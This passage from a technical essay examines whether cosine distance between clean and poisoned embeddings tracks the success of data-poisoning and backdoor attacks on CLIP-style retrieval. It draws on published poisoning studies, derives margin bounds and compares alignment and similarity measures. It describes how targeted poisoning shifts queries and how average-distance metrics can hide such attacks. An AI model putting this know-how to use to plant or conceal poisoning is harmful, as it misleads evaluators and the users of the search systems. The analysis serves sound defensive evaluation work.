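The attack on the balanced data was slightly weaker on every measure, but each difference was about one standard deviation of the repeats or less. The distance fell by half while attack success stayed roughly the same.

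The amount of training may explain this. The balanced dataset has about a fifth as many pairs, so ten epochs contain about a fifth as many training steps, and the clean and poisoned models have less opportunity to drift apart. If so, much of the distance on the full dataset came from ordinary fine-tuning rather than the poison. The comparison is imperfect because the paper does not name the attack behind the repeated distances, and the balanced result appears to come from a single run.

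Yang and colleagues also poisoned one model with two goals at once, so that sheep captions would retrieve aeroplanes and sofa captions would retrieve birds. On Flickr-PASCAL, the sheep captions put an aeroplane first in 35% of cases, with a MinRank of 2.2. The sofa captions put a bird first in fewer than 1% of cases, with a MinRank of 12.8. Both results come from the same poisoned model, which has only one average distance per encoder over the test collection. An evaluator can't tell from that average that one goal reached first place far more often than the other. They would at least have to compute the distance separately for sheep and sofa captions, which requires knowing the attacker's goals.

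One use of cosine distance in the paper did track the attack closely, but it compared captions with pictures rather than clean embeddings with poisoned ones. As a defence, Yang and colleagues measured the distance between each training caption and its picture, using a separate CLIP model that had not trained on the poisoned data. Correct pairs had distances around 0.75 and mismatched pairs around 0.85. Removing every pair above 0.80 before fine-tuning reduced the attack's Hit@10 from 0.936 to 0.016, while ordinary search worked about as well as before. This distance measures whether a caption and a picture match, and the search engine makes the same comparison.

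### How much the comparison can support

Yang and colleagues measured distances in models whose encoders had trained together, but they compared the encoders' contributions in models where only one could learn. When the text encoder is frozen, only the image encoder can change to bring sheep captions and aeroplane pictures together, whereas in joint training both encoders can. An encoder may therefore change quite differently in the two situations, and the paper reports no distances for the models with a frozen encoder.

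The frozen-encoder test also cannot determine how much each encoder contributed to the joint attack. On Flickr-PASCAL, training both encoders improved MinRank from 47.9 to 2.2. Training the image encoder alone achieved 98% of that improvement, and training the text encoder alone achieved 97%. These shares add up to 195% because either encoder can produce most of the improvement without the other. The test measures the effect of training one encoder alone, but the distance was measured after both were trained together. A closer comparison would be to replace one encoder in the jointly poisoned model with its clean version.

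The comparison of encoders also uses one goal per dataset. Sheep to aeroplanes seems easy, because when Yang and colleagues tried every combination of the 20 PASCAL classes, MinRank was around 10 in most cases. Goals with people as the target were harder, probably because many training pictures in other classes also show people. For the combinations across the 20 classes, they reported only MinRank and no runs with a frozen encoder, so the text encoder's advantage at Hit@1 might be specific to sheep and aeroplanes.

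The evidence from COCO is thin because its Hit@1 figures rest on only ten hits. Of the 250 boat captions, eight retrieved a dog image first with one model (Hit@1 of 0.032) and two did with the other (0.008). If each hit were equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Even this calculation assumes that the captions are independent, although groups of five describe the same picture.

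None of the COCO models was good at putting a dog first. The jointly trained model did so for three of the 250 captions, about as many as a random ordering would. The text encoder did so for eight, barely more than the six Yang and colleagues got when they used randomly chosen captions as a baseline. The gap at Hit@5 is better evidence, with 70 captions for the text encoder and 49 for the image encoder, but the paper has no repeats for COCO to show whether that gap would persist.

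The study also omits the most direct test of the distance, which is whether it grows with attack strength within one encoder. That is a more modest claim than that it can rank two different encoders. Yang and colleagues poisoned each dataset at several rates and found that the attack grew stronger as the rate increased. On Flickr-PASCAL, a poisoning rate of 0.03% brought MinRank down to 6. They also tracked the attack over ten epochs and found that it worked well after one or two, then fluctuated. They report no clean–poisoned distances for any of these models.

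It would also have been useful to measure the distance after the clean-data defence. The poisoning run took more than 12,000 steps, but fifty steps of fine-tuning on clean data then reduced Hit@10 on Flickr-PASCAL from 0.936 to 0.032. So little training may have left the encoders about as far from the clean model as before, in which case the distance would not have reflected the almost complete loss of the attack.

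*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) is a later study that attacks CLIP through its captions, using poisoning and backdoors during pre-training, and tests the attacks mainly in classification and retrieval. It adds to the evidence that the text side is vulnerable, but a successful attack through captions does not show that the text encoder moved further than the image encoder, since the training loss can change both. The paper predicts that its single-target attack would have only a localised effect on image generation that uses the poisoned text encoder, because the attack changes the label of one image without shifting whole categories. A distance averaged over a general test set would be poor at detecting such a narrow change.

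## Why a large shift can leave rankings alone and a small one can change them

A search ranking depends on where the items are, but the distance between a query's clean and poisoned embeddings doesn't take the items into account. It depends instead on where the query's embedding used to be, which has no effect on the current ranking because a search engine never compares the two embeddings.

In the derivations below, every embedding has length 1, as in CLIP. The clean encoder maps a query to $q$, the poisoned encoder maps it to $q'$, and the cosine distance between them is $D=1-q\cdot q'$.

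### Turning both encoders together

Let the poisoned model's embeddings, for texts and images alike, be the clean ones multiplied by the same orthogonal matrix $R$. A matrix is orthogonal if $R^\top R=I$, which means that it rotates or reflects the whole space without changing any length or angle. The score of an item $a$ becomes

$$(Rq)\cdot(Ra)=q^\top R^\top R\,a=q\cdot a$$

Rotating the whole embedding space by $R$ leaves every score unchanged, so the rankings, Hit@K and MinRank don't change either. The distance $1-q\cdot Rq$, however, depends on how far $R$ turns the space.

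The CLIP model that Yang and colleagues poisoned produces embeddings of 512 numbers. Grouping these into 256 pairs and rotating each pair by the same angle $\theta$ rotates every embedding by exactly $\theta$, so every input has a cosine distance of $1-\cos\theta$ between its original and rotated embeddings. An angle of 17.6 degrees gives 0.047, the average that Yang and colleagues measured for images on the balanced Flickr-PASCAL data. A right angle gives 1, and 180 degrees, which flips the sign of every number, gives 2, the largest possible distance. The search engine returns the same pictures in the same order after any of these rotations.

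CLIP's training loss depends on the embeddings only through these dot products, so a rotated model has the same loss as the original. Two models trained from different random starts can therefore differ by a rotation as well as in what they have learned. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (Ricci, Biondi and Pernici, 2026) estimates such a rotation before using a new model's queries to search a collection that an older model embedded. Yang and colleagues' clean and poisoned models started from the same public CLIP, so a large common rotation is unlikely, but the loss doesn't prevent a small one.

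Flipping the sign of every text embedding but not the image embeddings reverses the order of results for every query, so the worst match comes first. The cosine distance between clean and poisoned text embeddings is 2, the same as when both encoders' embeddings were flipped and the rankings did not change.

Even a large shift in one encoder can be harmless. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* that a change which moves every score by the same amount leaves the ranking untouched, however large it is. For example, suppose all pictures share a component, so each has an embedding $(0.6\cos\alpha,\;0.6\sin\alpha,\;0.8)$ with its own angle $\alpha$. A query at $(1,0,0)$ gives each picture a score of $0.6\cos\alpha$. If the query moves 60 degrees to $(0.5,0,0.87)$, the scores become about $0.3\cos\alpha+0.69$. The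 cosine distance between the clean and poisoned queries is 0.5 and the margins between scores have halved, but the ranking is the same because the order still depends only on $\cos\alpha$.

### How far a margin can move

A limit on the damage is easiest to derive when only the query moves, as it does in CLIP if the image encoder stays frozen. The length of the query's displacement follows directly from the distance:

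$$\|q'-q\|^2=\|q'\|^2+\|q\|^2-2\,q\cdot q'=2-2(1-D)=2D$$

The displacement therefore has length $\sqrt{2D}$. By the same reasoning, two items $a$ and $b$ whose cosine distance is $D_{ab}$ are $\sqrt{2D_{ab}}$ apart. The margin between them is $m=q\cdot a-q\cdot b=q\cdot(a-b)$, and it changes by

$$\Delta m=(q'-q)\cdot(a-b)$$

A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

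$$|\Delta m|\le\sqrt{2D}\,\sqrt{2D_{ab}}=2\sqrt{D\,D_{ab}}$$

The average distance for captions on the balanced Flickr-PASCAL data is $D=0.044$. If the two pictures are $D_{ab}=0.3$ apart, a shift of that size can change the margin between them by up to $2\sqrt{0.044\times0.3}\approx0.23$.

The same formula gives the smallest distance that can close a given margin, $D=m^2/(4D_{ab})$. For a margin of 0.10, this is about 0.008, less than a fifth of 0.044. Such a small shift suffices only if it points straight from the competitor towards the target. (Because the query has to stay at length 1, the exact minimum is 0.0084 instead of 0.0083.)

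These inputs are illustrative. The 0.044 is an average over a whole test set, from a model whose image encoder also changed, and the distance of 0.3 between the pictures is an assumption. The margin of 0.10 is roughly the gap between correct and mismatched caption–picture pairs in the filtering defence that Yang and colleagues tested. The gap between the two best results for a query is usually smaller.

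Ricci and colleagues prove a version of the bound for the first $K$ results. They define the margin $m$ as the score of the best relevant item minus the score of the $K$th-best irrelevant one, and show that it changes by at most $2\|q-q'\|$. This equals the bound above with $D_{ab}=2$, where the two items point in opposite directions, so it is looser but requires no knowledge of the items. If the margin is 0.10, at least one relevant item stays in the first $K$ results as long as the query's clean–poisoned distance is below $m^2/8=0.00125$. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) gives a related guarantee for changes to the query text or image itself, such as the addition of a trigger. Retrieval stays perfect if the change is smaller than the margin divided by the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch the distance between two inputs.

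When the items move as well, each score can change by up to $\sqrt{2D_q}+\sqrt{2D_a}$, where $D_q$ and $D_a$ are the clean–poisoned distances of the query and the item. Distances of 0.044 for the query and 0.047 for the pictures allow a change of about 0.60 per score. Zhou and colleagues show that if no score changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the first item is certain to stay first only if it leads by at least $2\varepsilon$, because it can lose $\varepsilon$ while a competitor gains $\varepsilon$. Here the lead would have to be about 1.2, twelve times the gap of 0.10 between correct and mismatched pairs. Distances of this size therefore don't determine whether the ranking changes, and rotating all the embeddings together could produce similar distances without changing any score.

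*PAGR* (2026), a framework for retrieval with language models, proves that the same condition, applied to the gap between places $k$ and $k+1$, keeps the set of the first $k$ results unchanged. It also cautions that a stable ranking can be incorrect. If the clean model already ranked the attacker's target first, a ranking guaranteed not to change would keep that error.

### The direction of the shift

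A two-dimensional example shows that the size of a shift only weakly determines its effect. The query's clean embedding points at 0 degrees, the correct picture is at −10 degrees and the attacker's target is at +15 degrees. One poisoned encoder turns the query by +5 degrees and another turns it by −60 degrees, and both leave the pictures where they are. The 5-degree turn puts the query 10 degrees from the target and 15 from the correct picture, so the target ranks first. After the 60-degree turn, the correct picture still ranks first because it is 50 degrees away and the target is 75.

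| | Clean query | Turned by +5° | Turned by −60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the correct picture | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.643 |
| Similarity to the target | 0.966 | 0.985 | 0.259 |
| First result | correct | target | correct |
| Clean–poisoned distance | 0 | 0.004 | 0.5 |

The turn of +5 degrees puts the target first. The turn of −60 degrees produces a cosine distance about 130 times as large, but it increases the correct picture's lead over the target from 0.02 to 0.38. In a larger collection, other pictures would probably lie near −60 degrees and outrank the correct one, so users would get bad results, but not the ones the attacker wanted.

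To separate direction from size, write $t$ for the target, $c$ for its competitor and $\delta=q'-q$ for the query's displacement. Let $u=(t-c)/\|t-c\|$ be the direction from the competitor to the target. The displacement then splits into a part along $u$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\delta=(\delta\cdot u)\,u+\delta_\perp,\qquad 2D=(\delta\cdot u)^2+\|\delta_\perp\|^2$$

The perpendicular part adds nothing to $\delta\cdot(t-c)$, so it has no effect on which of the two items ranks higher. The distance counts both parts equally. If $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between $\delta$ and $u$, the target's gain on its competitor is exactly

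$$\Delta=2\kappa\sqrt{D\,D_{tc}}$$

where $D_{tc}$ is the distance between the target and the competitor. In the planar example, $\kappa$ is 1 for the turn of +5 degrees and −0.84 for the turn of −60 degrees.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to $u$. For a random direction in 512 dimensions, $\kappa$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. With the earlier inputs and a clean–poisoned distance of 0.044, a random shift would typically change the margin by about 0.01, while a shift aimed at the target would change it by 0.23. Random shifts can still reorder items that are almost tied, but they don't tend to favour the attacker's target.

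Engineers who compress search indexes face a similar problem, because replacing an item's vector $x$ with a compressed approximation $\tilde x$ also displaces it. The usual approach was to make the displacement $\|x-\tilde x\|$ as short as possible. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) explains that this also minimises the average squared error in the scores if queries are spread evenly over all directions, but generally not otherwise. The size of the displacement is therefore the right measure when queries are evenly spread, but a targeted attack fits that condition poorly because the attacker cares about a few queries and one direction.

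*Accelerating Large-Scale Inference with Anisotropic Vector Quantization* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2019) splits the error in approximating an item's vector into a part parallel to that vector and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part matters more for queries that score the item highly, which are the queries whose results might include it. The paper gives an example in which the closer of two approximations is worse for search, and reports that penalising parallel error more heavily improved search on standard benchmarks. The split is based on the item's own direction rather than the line from competitor to target, but the reason for it is the same.

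A document's embedding can also move perpendicular to the query's embedding without losing its score. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the embeddings of medical exam questions with the embeddings of the same questions followed by other text. For the retriever Contriever, the added text moved the embedding at an angle of 93 to 99 degrees to the question's embedding. The dot product with the question changed by 0.13 or less on average, compared with 2.95 for the question with itself. The encoder was unmodified, so its clean–poisoned distance was zero, but the measurements show that real text can produce nearly perpendicular shifts.

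Xian and colleagues also found that Contriever's queries were about 70 degrees from their top five results, so the angles of 10 and 15 degrees in the planar example are unrealistically small. The argument still holds because a ranking depends on the differences between scores, not on how high they are.

A shift can even improve the results. Ricci and colleagues searched with photographs for captions that an older CLIP model had embedded. After aligning that model with a newer CLIP model, they moved each photograph's embedding from the old model's version towards the new one's. On the dataset Flickr30k, the top result was a correct caption for 40.6% of the unmoved queries. Moving the queries 70% of the way raised this to 48.0%, but moving them the whole way raised it only to 42.9%. Accuracy therefore did not rise or fall steadily with distance from the old embedding.

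### Measured shifts and changed results

Zhou and colleagues tested how closely the size of a change in embeddings is related to its effect on rankings. They studied quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory and slightly shifts all of its embeddings. Because rounding has no target, they measured whether the first result changed, not whether an attacker succeeded.

One experiment used the same text encoder vectors for search and as input to a simple classifier. Rounding the encoder's weights to 4 bits changed an average of 8.6% of the predicted classes and 41.2% of the first search results across three datasets. Because the distances between the clean and rounded vectors were the same for both tasks, no measure of how far the vectors moved could have predicted both figures without information about the task.

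Classifiers and retrievers differ in their margins, the gaps in score between the top item and the next. Training a classifier separates the correct class from every other class, but training a retriever separates a matching document only from the documents sampled alongside it, so nothing pushes the best result for a query away from the second best. In one set of measurements, the top item was far enough ahead for its rank to be guaranteed in 85.8% of classification inputs but only 3.5% of search queries. High dimensionality may add to the problem, since *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) argues that scores bunch around zero as embeddings become nearly perpendicular to one another.

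Across 2,118 combinations of model, task and rounding method, Zhou and colleagues computed rank correlations with the share of top results that changed. The size of the perturbation, measured as the largest change in any score, had a correlation of only +0.05. The gap between the two best scores had a correlation of −0.58, and that gap divided by twice the perturbation had −0.88. The +0.05 probably understates how informative size can be, because it pools classifier scores with cosine similarities, and a perturbation of a given size is not equivalent on their different scales. But the perturbation is also measured on the scores, which are one step closer to the ranking than the embeddings are.

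Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, compared cosine distance with a measure based on neighbours. They trained word embeddings on copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart, varying the number of dimensions and the precision of the stored vectors, then counted how often classifiers built on the two versions disagreed. The average cosine distance between the two versions of each word, after alignment, had rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.70 with disagreement, depending on the task and the training method. A measure of how many of a word's five nearest neighbours had changed had correlations of 0.74 to 0.92, and its correlation was higher in all nine comparisons.

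Those embeddings were not poisoned, and the study measured classification rather than search. Its results still support distance more than the rounding experiments do. The correlation was positive in every comparison and reached 0.70 in one, so distance gave some information about changed predictions, but much less consistently than the neighbours did.

### Averages over many queries

Most evaluators report one average distance for a whole test set, which can hide an attack on a small part of it. If a share $p$ of the queries is under attack, the average is

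$$\bar D=p\,D_{\text{attacked}}+(1-p)\,D_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose 5% of queries move a cosine distance of 0.20 towards the attacker's target, and the other 95% move by 0.03. The average is $0.05\times0.20+0.95\times0.03=0.0385$. Applying the same 17.6-degree rotation to both encoders moves every query by 0.047 but changes no result. An evaluator who compared the two averages would conclude that the harmless rotation was the stronger attack.

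The 5% in this example matches the share of sheep captions in the Flickr-PASCAL test set. With everything else unchanged, those captions would have to move by a cosine distance of 0.37 to raise the average to 0.047. Boat captions make up only 1.3% of the COCO captions, so they would have to move by more than 1.3, an angle of well over 90 degrees.

Restricting the average to attacked queries solves only part of the problem. An attack succeeds on a query when the shift crosses a threshold, and the average distance doesn't show how many queries crossed it. Suppose ten attacked queries each need to shift by a distance of 0.0084 for the target to overtake its competitor. An attack that moves all ten by 0.006 in the right direction has an average distance of 0.006 and succeeds on none of them. An attack that moves only five of them, each by 0.010 in the right direction, has a lower average of 0.005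 and succeeds on five.

Averages of retrieval success can hide changes too. When Zhou and colleagues rounded the weights of a large CLIP model, the share of captions whose top result was their own picture fell by only 1.3%. But the top result changed for 24.6% of captions, and about one in nine previously correct results became wrong. The average fell so little because almost as many results changed from wrong to correct. For a targeted attack, Hit@K avoids this problem if it counts only the attacker's target on the attacked queries.

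### When distance does follow attack strength

The formula for the target's gain also shows when distance is a reasonable substitute for attack success. The target overtakes a competitor that leads by $m$ when

$$2\kappa\sqrt{D\,D_{tc}}>m$$

If $\kappa$, $D_{tc}$ and $m$ are about the same for all the encoders being compared, only $D$ varies, and the encoder with the larger distance has the stronger attack. This could happen when a researcher poisons copies of one model toward the same goal, using increasing amounts of the same data.

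To compare attacks by cosine distance, the encoders have to share a starting model, since otherwise a rotation can add any amount to the distance. They also need similar amounts of ordinary training, which causes drift of its own. When this drift is perpendicular to the attack's shift and both are small, their distances roughly add. An encoder with 0.030 of drift and 0.010 of attack is about 0.040 from the clean encoder, while one with 0.045 of drift and 0.001 of attack is about 0.046 away. The second encoder is further from the clean one, but its attack is much weaker.

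The direction of the shift must also stay the same, so that $\kappa$ does not vary. A different target or attack method can change the direction, and so can a defence that turns the query away from the target without returning it to its clean position.

The required distance grows with the square of the margin. With $D_{tc}=0.3$ and a shift aimed straight at the target, closing a margin of 0.02 takes a distance of about 0.0003, and closing a margin of 0.10 takes 25 times as much. Distances are therefore not comparable between goals with different margins. An attack may also need very different distances to bring a target into the first ten results and into first place, because it has to overtake different competitors, with different margins.

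Finally, the distance has to come from the attacked inputs. The table below shows how success would then grow if the target's competitors led by margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.20, again with $D_{tc}=0.3$. The percentages are calculated from the formula and are not experimental results.

| Distance on attacked queries | Success, shift aimed at the target ($\kappa=1$) | Success, shift partly aimed ($\kappa=0.5$) |
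|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17% | 9% |
| 0.004 | 35% | 17% |
| 0.016 | 69% | 35% |
| 0.036 | 100% | 52% |

Within either column, a larger distance always means a stronger attack, although the distance has to quadruple for success to double. Distances are not comparable between the columns, because a distance of 0.004 with good aim achieves as much as 0.016 with poor aim. Once the attack with good aim succeeds on every query, further movement increases the distance without making the attack stronger.

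To check these conditions, an evaluator must know the attacker's chosen queries and target items. With that information, the evaluator can usually run the searches and count the hits directly.

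## Comparing two encoders fairly

Two versions of the same encoder, trained from scratch on the same clean data with different random seeds, will probably produce embeddings of the same sentence that have a cosine distance of about 1. This is because training leaves the embedding space's rotation arbitrary, and unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The distance between a clean encoder's embeddings and those of a poisoned encoder trained from scratch would also be about 1, whether the attack worked on every query or on none.

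Encoders fine-tuned from one checkpoint, like the CLIP models of Yang and colleagues, are easier to compare because they start with the same embeddings and training usually changes these only partly. Even without poison, the encoders still drift apart, because ordinary training moves the embeddings and the random seed changes the order of the examples. This drift can also change behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) used 100 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned from one checkpoint with different seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

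### The clean–clean baseline

The clean–clean baseline is the distance between two encoders trained on clean data with the same procedure but different seeds. Ding and colleagues use a similar baseline, calling a difference between two networks detectable only if it is larger than the difference produced by a new random initialisation.

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes one clean encoder as a reference, then five more clean encoders and five poisoned ones, each with its own seed. The invented figures below are average distances from the reference over the same test captions.

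| Encoders | Distances from the reference | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.082, 0.088, 0.090, 0.094, 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Poisoned | 0.093, 0.099, 0.101, 0.105, 0.112 | 0.102 |

Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.012, so most of the 0.102 is ordinary drift. To see why subtraction works, write a clean embedding as $m+e_i$, where $m$ is the average over seeds and $e_i$ is the random drift of run $i$. Suppose poisoning adds the same shift $a$ in every run and leaves the amount of drift unchanged. With $v$ for the average squared length of the drift, the average squared distance between embeddings is $2v$ for two clean runs and $2v+\|a\|^2$ for a clean and a poisoned run. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so

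$$\bar D_{\text{clean–poisoned}}-\bar D_{\text{clean–clean}}=\tfrac12\|a\|^2$$

An excess of 0.012 corresponds to a shift of length 0.155, or about 9 degrees. Subtracting angles instead of distances would give only 1.6 degrees (26.1 minus 24.5), because angles don't add the way squared lengths do.

The evaluator can also test whether the excess could be due to chance. The poisoned encoder is further from the reference in 23 of the 25 pairings of a poisoned encoder with a clean one. Ten encoders can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only four of these give a count of 23 or more, so the p-value is 4/252, or 0.016.

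With only one poisoned encoder, the evaluator can count how many of $K$ clean encoders are at least as far from the reference:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k:\,D_k\ge D_{\text{poisoned}}\}}{K+1}$$

Five clean encoders can't give a p-value below 1/6, however far away the poisoned one is. Reaching 0.05 takes nineteen.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use the same counting rule with a different baseline. They shuffle which embedding belongs to which input and recompute the similarity score to find the scores they would expect if two models had nothing in common. This baseline is sensible for a language model and an image model trained separately, but too weak for two encoders from the same checkpoint, which have a great deal in common even if one is poisoned.

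Apart from the poison, the clean runs have to match the poisoned run in everything, including the starting checkpoint, number of steps and dataset size. If the attacker added 125 mismatched pairs, the clean runs should get 125 correct pairs in their place. A baseline is still needed when both runs use the same seed, since changing even a few examples alters the rest of training. If the attacker tampers with a finished model, the matching control is the same extra training without the backdoor. Struppek and colleagues effectively ran this control when they set the backdoor weight to zero.

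An average over all captions can hide a narrow attack, so an evaluator who knows which captions were attacked should compute the baseline and the excess for them separately. The main obstacle to measuring a baseline is the computing power needed to repeat training. Evaluators can easily repeat an hour of fine-tuning ten times, but few could repeat CLIP's original training even once.

### Orthogonal Procrustes alignment

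For encoders that don't share axes, an evaluator can rotate one set of embeddings to fit the other before measuring the distance. Put the clean embeddings of $n$ inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the poisoned embeddings of the same inputs in the rows of $Y$. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings the two sets closest together:

$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\|XR-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

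Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of its singular values. The best rotation is $R=UV^\top$, where $X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition. If all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine distance after alignment is $1-\|X^\top Y\|_*/n$.

Alignment removes any rotation that all the inputs share, which can include the attack itself. Suppose poisoning rotates the embedding of every sheep caption by the same 30 degrees towards the aeroplanes. The cosine distance on those captions is 0.13 before alignment, but it falls to zero if an evaluator fits $R$ to the sheep captions alone, because the best rotation undoes the attack. It is safer to fit $R$ to unrelated inputs and then apply it to the attacked ones.

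In CLIP, the same $R$ has to be applied to both encoders' embeddings. A sign flip in the caption embeddings reverses all the search results, but a rotation fitted only to captions would hide it completely. Fitting one $R$ to captions and pictures together would expose it.

Subtracting the average embedding from each set before aligning them, as many implementations do, can also hide an attack. If poisoning adds the same vector to every triggered query, pictures in that direction score higher and others score lower. Subtracting the average over the triggered queries removes the added vector.

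The rotation can also overfit, since it has 130,816 free parameters in 512 dimensions. For 5,000 inputs with random, unrelated embeddings, the best rotation would produce an average cosine similarity of roughly a quarter. Fitting $R$ on one set of inputs and measuring similarity on another avoids this.

### Stretched axes

A rotation can't undo a stretch, and some training methods leave the stretch of each axis arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for linear recommender models, which score an item for a user by the dot product of their embeddings. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix that stretches each coordinate by its own factor, then

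$$(D^{-1}q)\cdot(Da)=q\cdot a$$

Stretching the items by $D$ and shrinking the users to match leaves every score unchanged, so a training loss that depends only on the scores is the same for every choice of $D$. But $D$ changes the cosine similarities. Items at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a similarity of 0, and tripling the first coordinate moves them to $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, with a similarity of 0.8. Steck and colleagues derive a case in which a permissible choice of $D$ makes the similarity between any two different items zero.

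The algebra for similarities within one model also applies between two. If the clean encoder puts an item at $(1,1)$ and the poisoned one puts it at $(3,1)$, the cosine distance between them is 0.11, even though the search results could be identical.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the fault lies in the training, not in cosine similarity. CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1 inside the training loss, and stretching them unevenly would generally break that constraint. Scaling embeddings to length 1 only after training doesn't fix the problem, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions.

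The problem therefore mainly concerns retrievers trained on plain dot products. Even there, stretching the embeddings can leave the dot products unchanged only if queries and documents have separate encoders, since a shared encoder can't stretch one side and shrink the other. A penalty on the size of the embeddings also determined the amount of stretch in one of the models that Steck and colleagues analysed. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their derivations cover linear models and their experiment used simulated data.

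### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem of axes by comparing how each encoder arranges the inputs relative to one another. An evaluator subtracts the average embedding from each set, then computes the dot product of every pair of inputs within each encoder. This gives two $n\times n$ tables, $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$. Linear CKA, the usual version, is the cosine similarity of the two tables, read as long lists of numbers:

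$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

A CKA value of 1 means the two arrangements are the same up to rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and a common shift. The encoders' embeddings can have different numbers of dimensions. CKA became popular after *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) applied it to neural networks. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), CKA reliably matches corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, where several other measures fail.

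CKA can miss an attack for some of the same reasons as alignment. On caption embeddings alone, it gives a perfect score of 1 after the sign flip that reverses every search result, because it never compares captions with pictures. It is also less sensitive to attacks on a small share of captions, because if 5% are attacked, about 90% of the entries in each table involve no attacked caption.

CKA is hard to interpret on a small test set. Gröger and colleagues show that its expected value for unrelated embeddings grows with the number of dimensions $d$ relative to the number of inputs $n$. For random embeddings spread evenly over all dimensions, it is about $d/(n+d)$. Two unrelated encoders with 512 dimensions would therefore score about 0.5 on 500 inputs, the size of the Flickr-PASCAL test collection, and about 0.05 on 10,000. Real embeddings use their dimensions less evenly, which lowers these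 figures. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models also stabilized only with about 10,000 images.

Neighbour overlap is the share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two encoders have in common. Its chance level is much lower, at $k/(n-1)$, which is about 0.02 for ten neighbours among 500 inputs. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, much of the apparent similarity between large models in CKA-like measures disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained.

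### Representation measures tested against behaviour

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes representational measures, which compare embeddings or other internal activations, from functional measures, which compare outputs. Procrustes, CKA and the cosine distance between clean and poisoned embeddings are representational, while Hit@K is functional. Several groups have tested how well representational measures predict functional ones, but mostly on classifiers rather than search engines.

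Ding and colleagues first deleted principal components, the directions along which embeddings vary, from BERT's last layer. They started with the least important and trained a simple sentiment classifier on what was left. CKA exceeded the baseline between random seeds only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). Procrustes distance exceeded its baseline after they had deleted about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. CKA is less sensitive because the directions with the most variation dominate it.

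They then computed rank correlations between each measure and differences in accuracy, always comparing models with the most accurate one. A selection of their results:

| What varied between the models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning seed | misleading sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 |
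| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Training seed (image models) | corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The high correlations come from comparing different layers or badly damaged ones. A clean and a poisoned encoder are usually much more alike, with the same architecture, nearly the same data and similar accuracy on ordinary inputs. The closest match is the experiment with misleading sentences, in which all 100 models came from one checkpoint. The measures correlated moderately with accuracy on the misleading sentences, even though Ding and colleagues computed them on ordinary ones. This gives some support to measuring distance on ordinary inputs when the trigger is unknown. However, the models differed enormously in accuracy on the misleading sentences. The correlation almost vanished in the last two experiments, and Ding and colleagues suggest that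 smaller differences in accuracy may be part of the reason.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, put 24 measures through six tests on image, text and graph models. One test resembles a backdoor. They trained groups of models on data with an artificial feature that gave away the correct label, more reliably for some groups than for others. They then checked whether each measure rated models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups, using test inputs to which they had added the feature at random. A score of 1 means perfect separation:

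| Measure | Image classifier (ResNet18) | Text classifier (BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity after alignment | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Neighbour overlap | 1.00 | 0.64 |

All four measures identified the groups of image models perfectly but did much worse on the text models. The test inputs also contain the artificial feature, which gives the measures an advantage they lack when the evaluator doesn't know the trigger and so can't add the feature.

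No measure was best in every test. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. Cosine similarity after alignment had a rank correlation of 0.49 with differences in predictions for the BERT models, but only 0.08 for ResNet18. A measure's good result on one kind of encoder is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, which matters for CLIP because it has both an image encoder and a text encoder.

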